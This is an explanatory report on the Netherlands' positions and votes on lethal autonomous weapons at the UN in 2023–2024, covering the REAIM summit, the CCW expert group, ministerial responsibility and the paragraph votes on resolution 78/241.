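# The Netherlands and UN General Assembly votes on autonomous weapons, 2023–2024

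## The UN forums on autonomous weapons and who spoke for the Netherlands

Lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, select targets and apply force to them without further human action once activated. Governments have discussed possible rules for them in Geneva since May 2014. On 22 December 2023 the United Nations General Assembly in New York adopted its first resolution on the subject, resolution 78/241, and the Netherlands voted for it. In February 2023 the Dutch government had hosted REAIM, a summit in The Hague on the much wider subject of artificial intelligence in the armed forces. Kajsa Ollongren was the Dutch defence minister on both occasions. She had left office by late 2024, when the Assembly voted on separate resolutions on the two subjects.

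### Autonomous weapons and military AI

States have never agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon. *Killer Robots* (2024), a statement by Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, gives a usable short definition of these weapons as systems that select targets and apply force to them based on sensor data, without human input. If a soldier looks at a target on a screen and decides to shoot, the weapon is not autonomous in this sense, no matter how much software helped find the target.

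Military AI covers everything armed forces do with artificial intelligence. A drone that searches an area, uses image-recognition software to classify a vehicle as a tank and attacks it without an operator's approval is both an autonomous weapon and an example of military AI. A program that predicts which truck engines will break down, so that a depot can order parts in time, is only military AI. After the summit, the Dutch government wrote to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that AI has many military applications. The letter also discussed autonomous weapons, partly because the defence committee had asked for this.

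Not all autonomous weapons fall within the wider category of military AI. Human Rights Watch points out that some have existed for years, in limited types and settings. A naval gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles needs a radar and a fixed rule, but arguably no AI.

Delegations argued over these terms on 1 November 2023 in the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament. United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023) is the verbatim record of the debate. China complained that the draft of 78/241 mixed up "lethal autonomous weapons systems" with "autonomous weapons systems", which it regards as two different concepts. Türkiye objected that years of debate had produced no definition. Egypt wanted to ban fully autonomous weapons and regulate other military AI, and asked that guidelines on other military AI not get in the way of the ban. Its concern is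 directly relevant to countries like the Netherlands, which was active on both subjects.

### Geneva and New York

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. Its parties discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Brazil, which chaired the 2022 and 2023 sessions, told the First Committee that the group works in practice as an open-ended working group, in which observer states, the Red Cross and non-governmental organisations also take an active part.

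The group decides by consensus, so one state can block a result that every other state accepts. Human Rights Watch blames this rule for the lack of a substantive outcome, and accuses a handful of major military powers of using it to stop proposals for treaty negotiations. The United States gave the First Committee a more favourable account, citing more than 15 substantive proposals in two years and the eleven guiding principles that states adopted in 2019. Japan added that the group's 2023 report contained a consensus that states must not use lethal autonomous weapons systems incapable of complying with international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war. That consensus mostly restates what the law already requires.

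The CCW parties need consensus even to renew the mandate for talks. In *Meet the ambassador*, an interview on the Dutch government site Netherlands and You, disarmament ambassador Robert in den Bosch recalls one such negotiation running so late that the sound technician had gone home and the projection screen began to retract. Delegates photographed the text with their phones so that they could continue and approve the group's mandate for the next year. On 17 November 2023 the parties agreed to meet for up to 20 days across 2024 and 2025 and to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. bdnews24 (2026) reported that in March 2026, 128 states were still seeking consensus on a non-binding text that might lead to negotiations later.

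In the General Assembly, by contrast, every UN member has a vote, including states outside the CCW, and a majority is enough. Abstentions do not count against a text. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states, so no government has to change a weapons programme because of one. But they can start work inside the UN, as 78/241 did by requesting a report from the Secretary-General and putting LAWS on the next year's agenda. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots welcomed the text in *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023), its account of the committee vote, but conceded that the resolution did not call for negotiations.

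Because the two forums have different voting rules, governments arguing over the forum were also arguing over the outcome. A government that wants no treaty can block one in Geneva by withholding its agreement, but in New York it can be outvoted, as Russia and India were on 1 November 2023. Russia told the First Committee that the GGE, where it could block a treaty, was "the only and best forum", and in the same speech opposed any legally binding instrument and any moratorium.

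Some states that defended the CCW also supported new rules. Pakistan wanted the Geneva group to develop a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, and thought other UN disarmament bodies could take up broader questions of military AI alongside it. Argentina had co-sponsored a proposal for a binding protocol. China supported negotiating a ban on fully autonomous weapons once states had agreed on definitions, but said that new discussions in the Assembly would harm the existing process. Others defended the CCW on practical grounds. Australia valued it because it brings together states with diverse security interests, and Poland argued that other forums often lack technical and diplomatic capacity.

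Egypt and Indonesia took the opposite view. Egypt called progress in the GGE "quite minimal" and blamed states that believed they could keep a lasting lead in the technology. It wanted the work to proceed under UN auspices. Indonesia saw the draft as a step towards a dialogue that would include states outside the CCW.

A precedent also came up at the same meeting. CCW parties had once negotiated on cluster munitions, while a separate group of states concluded its own convention outside the CCW, through what diplomats call the Oslo process. Brazil still objected to that parallel process in 2023, and Russia voted against a resolution supporting the convention. The Netherlands is a committed party to the convention, according to In den Bosch's interview. The Dutch therefore seem unlikely to object in principle to treaties made outside the CCW, but this does not show where they wanted to negotiate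 on autonomous weapons.

Only a state's own statements can show which forum it preferred, because a vote for resolution 78/241 did not imply a preference. The United States and Australia both voted yes while telling the committee that they opposed any parallel process that would weaken the CCW.

### From a committee draft to a resolution

A resolution on disarmament starts as a draft in the First Committee, which includes all member states. Austria submitted the draft of resolution 78/241 on 11 October 2023 as L.56, and other states joined as co-sponsors. The committee voted on 1 November. A draft that passes goes to the full Assembly, where the same states vote again, and it becomes a resolution only if it passes there too. The "78" in the resolution's number refers to the Assembly's 78th annual session.

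The committee and Assembly tallies can differ because some delegations miss one of the votes and others change position. L.56 passed the committee by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the Assembly by 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions. Niger switched from no to abstaining, while Madagascar and South Sudan switched from yes to abstaining. A delegation can also tell the UN afterwards how it had meant to vote, as the Gambia did in November. The intended vote is then noted in the record, but the count doesn't change.

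Each draft has two parts. The preambular paragraphs come first and give the background, which covers earlier documents and meetings and the sponsors' concerns. The numbered operative paragraphs set out what the Assembly does, such as making a request or taking a decision. In operative paragraph 2 of L.56, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and write the report. Preambular paragraphs have less practical effect, but delegations argue over them because later drafts tend to borrow their wording. Iran objected to a mention of human rights in the sixth preambular paragraph of L.56, and to the seventh because it referred to an event that had excluded some member states.

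A delegation can ask for a separate vote on any paragraph. The committee votes on those paragraphs one by one, removes any that a majority rejects, and then votes on the text as a whole. On L.56 the committee held eleven such votes, on seven preambular and four operative paragraphs, and kept them all.

These votes let a state support a resolution while recording which parts it does not support, a detail that the final tally does not show. South Africa abstained on operative paragraph 2, citing the cost of the report and respect for the Geneva process, but voted for the draft as a whole. Poland abstained on three preambular paragraphs and also voted for the whole draft. China supported one preambular paragraph but abstained on the other ten and on the draft as a whole.

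Delegations can explain their votes before or after the voting. Sponsors may not explain a vote on their own text, so one can infer little from a sponsor's silence. The chair interrupted Germany's delegate under this rule when the delegate began to speak about a draft on ammunition that Germany had sponsored.

### Who decided and who spoke for the Netherlands

Ollongren became head of the Defence Ministry by royal decree on 10 January 2022 (Staatscourant, *Besluit van 10 januari 2022, nr. 2022000016*, 2022). Her term ended by decree on 2 July 2024 (Government of the Netherlands, *Besluit houdende ontslag van Mark Rutte als Minister-President*, 2024).

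The Foreign Ministry changed ministers more often. Wopke Hoekstra led it from 10 January 2022 to 1 September 2023 (Government of the Netherlands, *Wopke Hoekstra resigns as Foreign Minister of the Netherlands*, 2023). The trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, filled in for the next few days. Hanke Bruins Slot took over on 5 September (Government of the Netherlands, *Hanke Bruins Slot to be Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2023) and left on the same day as Ollongren. Caspar Veldkamp succeeded Bruins Slot at Foreign Affairs, and Ruben Brekelmans succeeded Ollongren at Defence (Staatscourant, *Besluit van 2 juli 2024, nr. 2024001708*, 2024).

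| Date | Event | Foreign minister | Defence minister |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15–16 February 2023 | REAIM summit, The Hague | Hoekstra | Ollongren |
| 1 November 2023 | First Committee vote on L.56 | Bruins Slot | Ollongren |
| 22 December 2023 | Assembly vote on resolution 78/241 | Bruins Slot | Ollongren |
| Late 2024 | Votes on the two resolutions of that year | Veldkamp | Brekelmans |

Only the 2023 votes fell within Ollongren's term, and casting them was not her responsibility because Dutch missions to the UN answer to the Foreign Ministry. According to Netherlands and You's *Departments*, an official description of the mission in Vienna, the permanent missions send their reports to that ministry and coordinate proposals and votes with other EU members as far as possible. The description does not name the official who signs voting instructions.

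Foreign ministers, however, have been the ones to answer for UN votes afterwards. In 2016 Bert Koenders wrote to parliament about a Dutch abstention on talks to ban nuclear weapons, according to NL Times' *Netherlands didn't vote on UN talks over international nuclear weapons ban* (2016). DutchNews' *The Netherlands again abstains in UN Gaza ceasefire vote* (2023) reports that Bruins Slot, by then a caretaker minister, defended an abstention on a Gaza ceasefire in the month of the Assembly vote on 78/241. Finabel's *Dutch Minister of Defence Sworn in After Record Long Formation Process* (2022) lists Ollongren's portfolio as general defence policy and international affairs such as NATO and the EU. It does not mention the UN, but the list gives examples and may not be complete.

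The foreign and defence ministries made policy on autonomous weapons together. The cabinet's position of June 2022 went to parliament in both ministers' names (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2022), in a letter that came from the Foreign Ministry's security policy department (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, *Kabinetsreactie op het AIV/CAVV advies ‘Autonome wapensystemen’*, 2022). Hoekstra and Ollongren defended it together in a committee debate that October (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van een commissiedebat*, 2022). In April 2023 they jointly answered an MP's questions about REAIM and a ban on fully autonomous weapons (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2023). Ollongren thus shared responsibility for the policy behind the votes, while the Foreign Ministry did the drafting and ran the diplomacy.

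In den Bosch usually spoke for the Netherlands in the First Committee. He has been disarmament ambassador since 1 September 2022 and heads the Dutch delegation to the committee, which votes on 60 to 70 resolutions a year. He joined the Foreign Ministry in 1986 but also ran the NATO desk at the Defence Ministry from 2013 to 2017, according to Netherlands and You's *Disarmament Ambassador Robert in den Bosch*. His October 2022 statement, *Seventy-Seventh Session of the UN General Assembly First Committee in New York* (in den Bosch, 2022), added national remarks to a European Union statement, so an EU text can also contain part of the Dutch position. In the full Assembly, someone else may speak. Yoka Brandt, the permanent representative in New York, delivered a Dutch explanation of vote there in September 2024 on an unrelated resolution (Brandt, 2024, *Explanation of Vote by the Kingdom of the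 Netherlands*).

In den Bosch later also became chair of the GGE, which Brazil had chaired in 2022 and 2023. He still held both posts in March 2026, when Le Poidevin (2026) interviewed him for Reuters. When he briefs other UN bodies as chair, as in his *GGE LAWS Briefing UN Disarmament Commission*, he represents the group's process and is not stating Dutch policy.

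## The REAIM summit and the Dutch position on autonomous weapons

The Dutch government decided well before the summit opened to discuss autonomous weapons separately from military AI. In a September 2022 call for proposals for REAIM sessions, it wrote that it was important to address concerns about LAWS "in the appropriate fora", while the summit would deal with the "broader topic" of military AI (Government of the Netherlands, 2022). It considered the GGE in Geneva the appropriate forum for LAWS.

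### A summit on military AI as a whole

In a Tweede Kamer committee debate on 5 October 2022, Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party asked for autonomous weapons to go on the REAIM summit's agenda. Salima Belhaj of the liberal party D66 thought the summit was the ideal moment to take big steps towards a treaty. Foreign minister Hoekstra replied that autonomous weapons and the summit's subject were not the same but overlapped considerably. He promised to see what could be fitted in, but warned that the summit would not come anywhere near solving the problem.

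In their letter to the Tweede Kamer of 26 January 2023, Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote that AI mattered for more than weapons and would be decisive for data analysis, decision support and reconnaissance. They set out a broad summit programme with three themes: the technical properties of AI, such as reliability and biased data; its responsible use in operations; and the governance tools that might help. Side topics included cyber defence, space, nuclear command and control, and drone swarms.

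The REAIM summit covered military AI in general, but the ministers presented it as their response to an April 2019 parliamentary motion on controlling new potential weapons of mass destruction. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM Summit Ministerial Round Table*, Hoekstra (2023) compared the moment to 1995, when states agreed to a CCW protocol banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had deployed them. The comparison suits autonomous weapons much better than military AI in general, which includes uses that nobody was proposing to ban, such as ordering spare parts.

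SIPRI (2023), a peace research institute in Stockholm, documented a session on autonomous weapons and international humanitarian law at the summit in The Hague. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that participants in the open sessions talked most about human-machine teaming and meaningful human control. Different institutions organised these sessions, which consisted of about 25 panels. The panels did not produce the summit's official text, which states discussed in a closed meeting on the second day.

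About 2,000 people from governments, armed forces, companies, universities and civil society attended. Eighty states took part in the closed meeting. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, and Ukraine did not attend either, according to the Reuters report *U.S., China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military AI* (Sterling, 2023). The mix of participants reflected the ministers' view that governments could not settle the subject among themselves because companies and universities outside the defence sector develop most AI.

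### The Call to Action

The summit ended with a Call to Action. Just Security puts the number of states that endorsed it at 57, while Hoekstra spoke of more than 60 at the closing event and wrote of almost 60 in April. The United States and China endorsed it. India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel attended but did not. Austria, which submitted the draft of resolution 78/241 eight months later, did not endorse it either.

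The REAIM (2023) text has 25 numbered points and creates no legal obligations. Most points begin with verbs such as "recognise", "invite" and "encourage". The firmest promises are to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when they use AI, and to continue an international dialogue that includes companies, academia and civil society. The text also invites states to write national strategies and share good practices. It comes closest to defining responsible use where it asks for military AI to comply with international law, which already binds states, and not to undermine "international security, stability and accountability".

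According to one point, armed forces that adopt AI too late may suffer a military disadvantage, and those that adopt it without enough testing may cause inadvertent harm. The first risk would be unlikely to appear in a text meant only to restrain the technology.

The words "autonomous" and "weapon" do not appear in the Call to Action, but some of it applies to autonomous weapons because many of them use AI. States that endorsed it agreed that "appropriate safeguards and human oversight" are important. The text does not address whether a drone that picks its own targets is acceptable, or what a person has to decide before such a drone attacks.

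Hoekstra also announced a Global Commission on AI to clarify how to define military AI and set out conditions for governing it. This postponed questions that the Call to Action had left open.

### Ollongren's statements

In her statement on the summit, Ollongren spoke mainly about what AI could do for the armed forces. The official summit report, the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), quotes her calling AI "of crucial importance to the armed forces of the future". She said AI would simplify operations and logistics and speed up decisions if suitable rules were in place, which would protect Dutch troops and limit casualties. She wanted to work on responsible use with the EU, NATO, non-governmental organisations, researchers and companies. Her statement does not mention autonomous weapons or the UN. In the same report, Hoekstra promised that the Netherlands would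 remain a driving force behind international agreements on military AI.

Ollongren's fullest remarks on autonomous weapons come from the October 2022 debate. She told the committee that opponents could hack such weapons and that the weapons could fail technically. She said that weapons that choose a target and decide on their own whether to attack it did not yet exist, but that people were working on them. When Van Dijk asked whether the government should refuse to accept fully autonomous weapons, she said that Hoekstra had already answered the question and that she fully agreed with him.

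She also said that the Netherlands had practically no weapons that fell under the definition of autonomous systems. She described the Goalkeeper, a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the Patriot air defence system as automatic systems under human control. A Goalkeeper's crew decides where to aim it and whether it may respond automatically, and can stop it. Under the Human Rights Watch definition, however, a Goalkeeper in automatic mode would arguably be an autonomous weapon, because it uses sensor data to select and fire at missiles. Ollongren wanted a ban with as many participating states as possible, but only if it clearly excluded weapons such as the Patriot.

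She was also optimistic about partial autonomy, for example in clearing sea mines and defending against hypersonic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to react. She argued that not investing in the technology was itself a security risk because it would advance without the Netherlands. She said human control should be a requirement from the research stage onwards, well before the Defence Ministry buys a weapon.

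Ollongren's other statements are joint letters and answers with Hoekstra, so they show what the two ministers agreed on rather than her own view. All of these statements predate the draft of resolution 78/241. She appears not to have commented publicly on the General Assembly votes later in 2023, although a comment may exist.

### From the 2022 letter to the 2023 GGE statement

The policy that Ollongren defended in October was less than four months old. In December 2021 two official advisory bodies, the AIV, which covers international affairs, and the CAVV, which covers public international law, published a joint report on autonomous weapons with ten recommendations. Hoekstra and Ollongren (2022) gave the government's response in *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*.

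The ministers sorted the countries in the debate into four groups:

1. countries that consider existing law adequate;
2. countries that want the law clarified but are not ready to support a ban;
3. countries that want to ban fully autonomous weapons, for example, and set obligations for the rest;
4. countries that want to ban a large number of autonomous weapons and regulate the rest strictly.

They wrote that the Netherlands had long belonged to the second group, but they now adopted "in full" the recommendation to pursue a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which in effect moved the country to the third group.

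The ministers attached conditions to the ban. Its definition had to be narrow enough to exclude the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, and broad enough to have some practical effect. The Defence Ministry had to remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an adversary might use. The ministers also thought it important that every state actively developing autonomous weapons join. This last condition is the hardest to meet, since Russia, for example, opposed any binding instrument. The ministers doubted that a treaty without the major military powers could be effective, which explains why the government stayed with the CCW, where all of them were represented.

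In a speech to the First Committee on 12 October 2022, a week after the committee debate, In den Bosch invited ministers from all over the world to the summit, which the government had announced at home in September. The summit was to produce a common agenda for keeping military AI within existing international law. He also said the Netherlands remained active in the GGE. For LAWS, by contrast, he called for further regulation and said states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons that cannot be used in accordance with international humanitarian law.

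The wording of the ban had shifted by then. In June the ministers had endorsed a ban on *fully autonomous* weapons, and In den Bosch now spoke of weapons that *cannot be used lawfully*. These categories may differ. A weapon could operate without any human involvement after launch and still be lawful in some settings, for instance against warships in an empty stretch of sea. The June letter had already drawn a general distinction between weapons that can comply with the law and weapons that cannot. In February 2023 the D66 MP Hammelburg asked ministers Hoekstra and Ollongren what they were doing to achieve a ban on fully autonomous weapons (*Vragen van het lid Hammelburg (D66) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken*, 2023). The ministers kept to the new wording in their April reply, saying they were seeking a ban on those that could not be used in line with international law. They added that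 states had not agreed on a definition of an autonomous weapon or on where partial autonomy ends and full autonomy begins.

In den Bosch gave a fuller account of the position in Geneva on 15 May 2023, at the start of the GGE's second session of that year (in den Bosch, 2023, *Opening statement 2nd session of the GGE LAWS 2023, Geneva*). He first called both LAWS and "the broader topic of the use of AI in the military domain" key priorities for the Netherlands. He said REAIM had laid the foundations for discussing future norms on the broader topic, and that "in the meantime" he looked forward to constructive talks in Geneva. He did not suggest that the GGE should use the Call to Action in its own work.

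He then asked the group to include two ideas in its report because he saw broad consensus emerging on them. The first was the two-tier approach, under which states should explicitly prohibit weapons whose autonomous functions make them impossible to use in accordance with international law, and should clarify through additional regulation how they may use other autonomous weapons. The second was that the purpose of this regulation is to maintain human judgement and control when states develop and use these weapons. He did not define control. The 2022 letter had also left it undefined, on the grounds that the degree of control needed depends on the situation.

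In den Bosch said that the Netherlands supported "a legally binding document" on autonomous weapons. He backed the chair's proposal that the GGE keep working and develop a single set of measures, and acknowledged that some CCW parties were not ready for this. The statement was firmer than the one of October 2022, which had called for regulation without specifying its legal form. But it was not a complete change of course, because the June 2022 letter had already mentioned the option of a CCW protocol, which would bind the states that joined it. In den Bosch set no deadline, did not threaten to move the negotiations elsewhere, and asked delegations that wanted to go further to "come along for the ride" as far as it would go that year.

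### The two tiers applied to a loitering munition

A loitering munition circles over an area until it attacks a target. In the October debate, Ollongren described three types, using the categories of the Defence Ministry's advisory committee on weapons law. The first attacks only when a person orders it to. The second selects and attacks targets by itself, following parameters set in advance, but a person may be able to call off the attack. The third does the same, but nobody can call off the attack. The committee had less serious legal and ethical objections to the first type than to the other two.

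The first type is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person decides on each attack. The third clearly is one, but its tier depends on what it can do. Suppose its software looks for people carrying rifles and cannot tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is surrendering, whom the law of war protects. If the munition could not reliably avoid attacking surrendering soldiers in any setting, it belongs in the first tier and the Dutch would ban it.

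Suppose instead that the software recognises only a particular type of warship. An operator could probably predict what the munition would hit if it were used far out at sea, for two hours and within a fixed area. It would then belong in the second tier, where states would regulate its use. The 2022 letter mentions suitable criteria, such as the type of target, the duration of use, the geographical area and the interaction between the operator and the machine. In a busy harbour, the same munition might hit a ship full of civilians. The ban would not cover it, because it can be used lawfully elsewhere, so preventing such harm would depend on how strict the second-tier rules were. The Dutch statements of 2022 and 2023 set no specific limits for that tier, which leaves open how much the approach would restrict in practice.

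### Criticism of the summit's breadth

Critics of the summit worried that it would help governments avoid a treaty. *'Responsible AI' in the Military Domain* (Opinio Juris, 2023), an article that grew out of a panel at the summit, makes this case in most detail. It argues that nobody has settled what "responsible" means, so each state can decide which uses qualify, write its own voluntary code and point to that as its contribution. The more governments see such codes as sufficient, the weaker the case for a common binding rule becomes. The article also cites the AI scholar Stuart Russell, who asked at the summit whether armed forces will use AI responsibly and argued that, if they won't, governments have to think about binding norms.

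Others criticised the Call to Action itself. Stop Killer Robots, in *USA announces feeble Political Declaration* (2023), called its vision "vague and incoherent" and said it resisted the momentum towards a treaty. Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, told Reuters that it would let states develop military AI however they liked as long as they could call it responsible, and asked, "Where is the enforcement mechanism?" The Australian group Safe Ground called the whole summit a "missed opportunity", according to Gizmodo.

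The best evidence for this criticism is that the United States used the summit to launch its own political declaration on military AI and autonomy. Stop Killer Robots noted that in the UN talks the United States and five other countries had proposed prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others, whereas the new declaration did neither. The summit had therefore given the United States a platform for a weaker text than its earlier proposal. But the Dutch did not write the declaration, and some of the harshest comments that week, including those of Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, were about it and not the Call to Action.

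Hammelburg raised a similar objection, asking the ministers why they had not sought a political commitment to a ban at the summit. Hoekstra and Ollongren wrote in reply that they had chosen a broad and inclusive approach to move the subject up the international agenda and improve understanding of it, which could contribute to stronger regulation in time. They stressed that the United States and China supported the Call to Action, and called it fully compatible ("goed verenigbaar") with their efforts to achieve a ban. They added that negotiations on autonomous weapons outside the CCW had only limited support.

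The claim of compatibility is sound. Nothing in the Call to Action rules out a treaty, and the Dutch remained engaged with the subject after the summit. A week later, the Netherlands attended a conference on autonomous weapons in Costa Rica as an observer, according to the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*. The Latin American and Caribbean states there called for a binding instrument, and within three months In den Bosch supported one in Geneva.

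The ministers went further and listed REAIM among the ways in which the Netherlands was working towards an agreement in the GGE, which implies that the summit would actively help the talks on autonomous weapons. The texts offer little support for this. The REAIM text does not mention the GGE, and its points on accountability and oversight are vaguer than the control that In den Bosch wanted the GGE to require. He linked the summit only to norms on military AI in general. The support of the United States and China shows that the Dutch could bring rivals together on military AI, but both countries could endorse the text without accepting any limit on a weapon. Talks on military AI may build trust or technical understanding that later helps in Geneva, but neither the ministers nor In den Bosch gave an example.

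The critics' prediction is just as hard to confirm, because nobody can tell whether governments would have moved faster without REAIM. Their campaign for a treaty did not collapse after the summit, and even Opinio Juris saw a more constructive mood at the GGE session of March 2023. Before the second summit in 2024, Stop Killer Robots still warned in *Will REAIM live up to its…aims?* (2024) that states "should not get distracted" from a treaty. By then Austria had already taken autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, with a draft resolution that mentioned the Dutch summit.

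## The Dutch vote for resolution 78/241 in 2023

The Netherlands was one of the 27 original sponsors of the Austrian draft, L.56, along with Austria, Germany, Italy and Norway, according to the UN library's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023). The record lists 16 more sponsors that joined later. Sponsoring a draft commits a state more than voting for it, because sponsors put their names to the text before the vote. South Korea, the Dutch partner in organising REAIM, voted for the draft without sponsoring it, as did the United States and Australia.

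According to Stop Killer Robots, states from several regions developed the text through consultations in Geneva and New York. The Dutch may have influenced the wording, but the list of sponsors doesn't show how much.

### What the Assembly asked for

The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023), is two pages long, with nine preambular and four operative paragraphs. In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly stresses an "urgent need" to address concerns about autonomous weapons, "in particular" through the GGE in Geneva. This wording prioritizes the GGE but leaves room for other forums.

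In the second paragraph, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a report on states' views, including their views on the role of humans in the use of force. The report had to reflect "the full range of views" and include them in an annex, so it would also cover the views of opponents of new rules. The Assembly did not ask for recommendations. In the third paragraph, it asked the Secretary-General to invite contributions from the Red Cross, civil society, scientists, industry and international organisations. The fourth paragraph put LAWS on the agenda of the next annual session. The UN Secretary-General's report, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), came out the following July.

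The resolution does not call for treaty negotiations, define an autonomous weapon or set a deadline. On 5 October 2023, six days before Austria submitted the draft, Secretary-General António Guterres and Red Cross president Mirjana Spoljaric had already appealed to states to negotiate a treaty by 2026, as Human Rights Watch recounts. The Holy See, an observer without a vote, supported that date in the committee on 24 October (UN General Assembly, *First Committee 20th meeting*, 2023). The resolution's ninth preambular paragraph recognises the Secretary-General's efforts on autonomous weapons but does not mention the date.

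The text also omits the two-tier approach, which In den Bosch had asked the GGE in May to include in its report. The Dutch thus sponsored a text that started a process in New York but left out the main points of their own policy. Switzerland, another early sponsor that favoured two tiers, explained in the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 19th meeting* (2023) that it did so to give the CCW the impetus to start negotiations on regulating these weapons. This reason would also make sense for the Netherlands, which preferred to negotiate in the CCW, but the Swiss were speaking only for themselves.

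### Objections from Russia and China

Russia gave its reasons before the voting began. It defended the GGE as the only proper forum and complained that the draft dwelt on risks. It told the committee that presentations in Geneva had demonstrated the value of autonomous weapons in defence, in fighting terrorism and against mines, and that they could make fewer errors than human operators. Russia also argued that existing international law applied fully and needed no update.

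The second preambular paragraph partly meets Russia's complaint about balance, because in it the Assembly recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances. But this refers to new technologies in general, and no paragraph mentions a benefit of autonomous weapons themselves. Russia's complaint was therefore partly justified, although this does not mean that the risks were exaggerated.

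Russia abstained on the paragraph about the urgent need to act and on the request for states' views. It voted against inviting outside organisations to contribute and against the new agenda item. These votes fit its stated fear that the subject would move from Geneva to the UN. A single report could inform the GGE's work, whereas an agenda item would let the Assembly take further decisions, as it did in 2024.

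Russia's claim that the draft would undermine the GGE has less support. Sixteen days after the committee vote, the CCW parties agreed by consensus on a new mandate for the group, which Russia could have blocked. The resolution may still have harmed the Geneva talks, for example by making some delegations more cautious, but it did not stop them.

China's complaint about terminology is accurate. The resolution uses "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in its title, in the request for states' views and in the agenda item, but "autonomous weapons systems" in the first operative paragraph and several preambular ones. If the terms differ in meaning, the wider one could include weapons designed to disable equipment without killing anyone. Israel, which abstained, also warned that dropping "lethal" would broaden the debate and slow it down. But the word does not clearly separate weapons that kill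 people from those that disable equipment, because a weapon aimed at a vehicle can kill the people inside.

China's second concern, that discussions in the Assembly would harm those in Geneva, had wider support. Türkiye acknowledged that the sponsors had amended the draft to emphasise the CCW, but still saw a risk of a competing process and abstained. India voted no, partly because it thought parallel mandates would duplicate work. It also objected to concepts that states had not agreed on, such as "regional stability".

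### The two votes

The Netherlands voted yes in the First Committee on 1 November and in the full Assembly on 22 December, according to the committee's record and the Assembly's roll call, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (UN General Assembly, 2023). In committee, it also voted yes on all eleven paragraphs put to separate votes.

The table lists the results in the order yes, no, abstain. They come from *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2023*, a compilation by Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom.

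| Paragraph | First Committee | Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Preambular 1: international law applies | 148–1–12 | 139–1–12 |
| Preambular 3: concerns about military technology | 151–0–11 | 139–0–12 |
| Preambular 4: arms race and stability | 149–1–13 | 137–1–14 |
| Preambular 6: Human Rights Council resolution | 148–5–8 | 137–5–9 |
| Preambular 7: summit in The Hague and other conferences | 147–4–11 | 136–4–12 |
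| Preambular 8: contributions of UN bodies, civil society and others | 152–0–12 | 140–0–13 |
| Preambular 9: Secretary-General's efforts | 152–0–13 | 138–0–14 |
| Operative 1: urgent need to act | 154–0–12 | 140–0–13 |
| Operative 2: report on states' views | 150–0–16 | 139–0–14 |
| Operative 3: views of other organisations | 152–3–9 | 139–3–10 |
| Operative 4: agenda item | 154–3–9 | 140–3–10 |
| Whole text | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |

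Nobody asked for a separate vote on the second preambular paragraph, about the promise of new technology, or on the fifth, which welcomes the GGE's work.

The yes total for the whole text fell from 164 in the November committee vote to 152 in the December Assembly vote, although no state moved from yes to no. Of the 26 UN members that did not vote in December, 13 had voted yes in November. Madagascar and South Sudan moved from yes to abstaining. The Gambia, Grenada and Seychelles, which had missed the committee vote, voted yes in the Assembly.

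A government that did not vote had not necessarily changed its mind. Five of the 26 were sponsors, and two of those, Fiji and Antigua and Barbuda, missed both votes. The timing may have contributed, because 22 December was the last Friday before Christmas. Some drafts on other subjects also lost yes votes between the committee and the Assembly. A text on verifying nuclear disarmament lost eight, and one on help for victims of nuclear weapons lost ten.

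### The paragraph on the summit in The Hague

In the seventh preambular paragraph, the Assembly acknowledges the "important contribution" of international and regional conferences and gives four examples from 2023. The first is the summit that the Netherlands hosted and co-organised with South Korea on 15 and 16 February. The others are conferences in Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago.

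The paragraph does not name REAIM or state its subject, so a reader who had never heard of it would probably take it for another conference on autonomous weapons. In den Bosch was more precise when he later spoke as chair of the GGE at a conference in Vienna. In the Government of the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, he mentioned the same four events among others, but said the Dutch one was about "the broader application of AI in the military domain".

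The paragraph slightly supports the claim Hoekstra and Ollongren had made to parliament in April that REAIM was helping the talks on autonomous weapons, since even Austria, which had not endorsed the Call to Action, credited the summit. But the paragraph does not specify what the summit contributed, and all four hosts it names were original sponsors of the draft, so they were partly praising their own events. Brazil and South Africa voted to keep the paragraph although they had not endorsed the Call to Action, so a yes vote did not imply agreement with what the summit had produced.

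The paragraph received the fewest yes votes of the eleven in both rounds, although only by one vote. In committee, Belarus, Mali, North Korea and Russia voted against it. Cuba voted for the other ten paragraphs but abstained on this one without giving a reason. China also abstained despite having endorsed the Call to Action, but it abstained on almost everything else.

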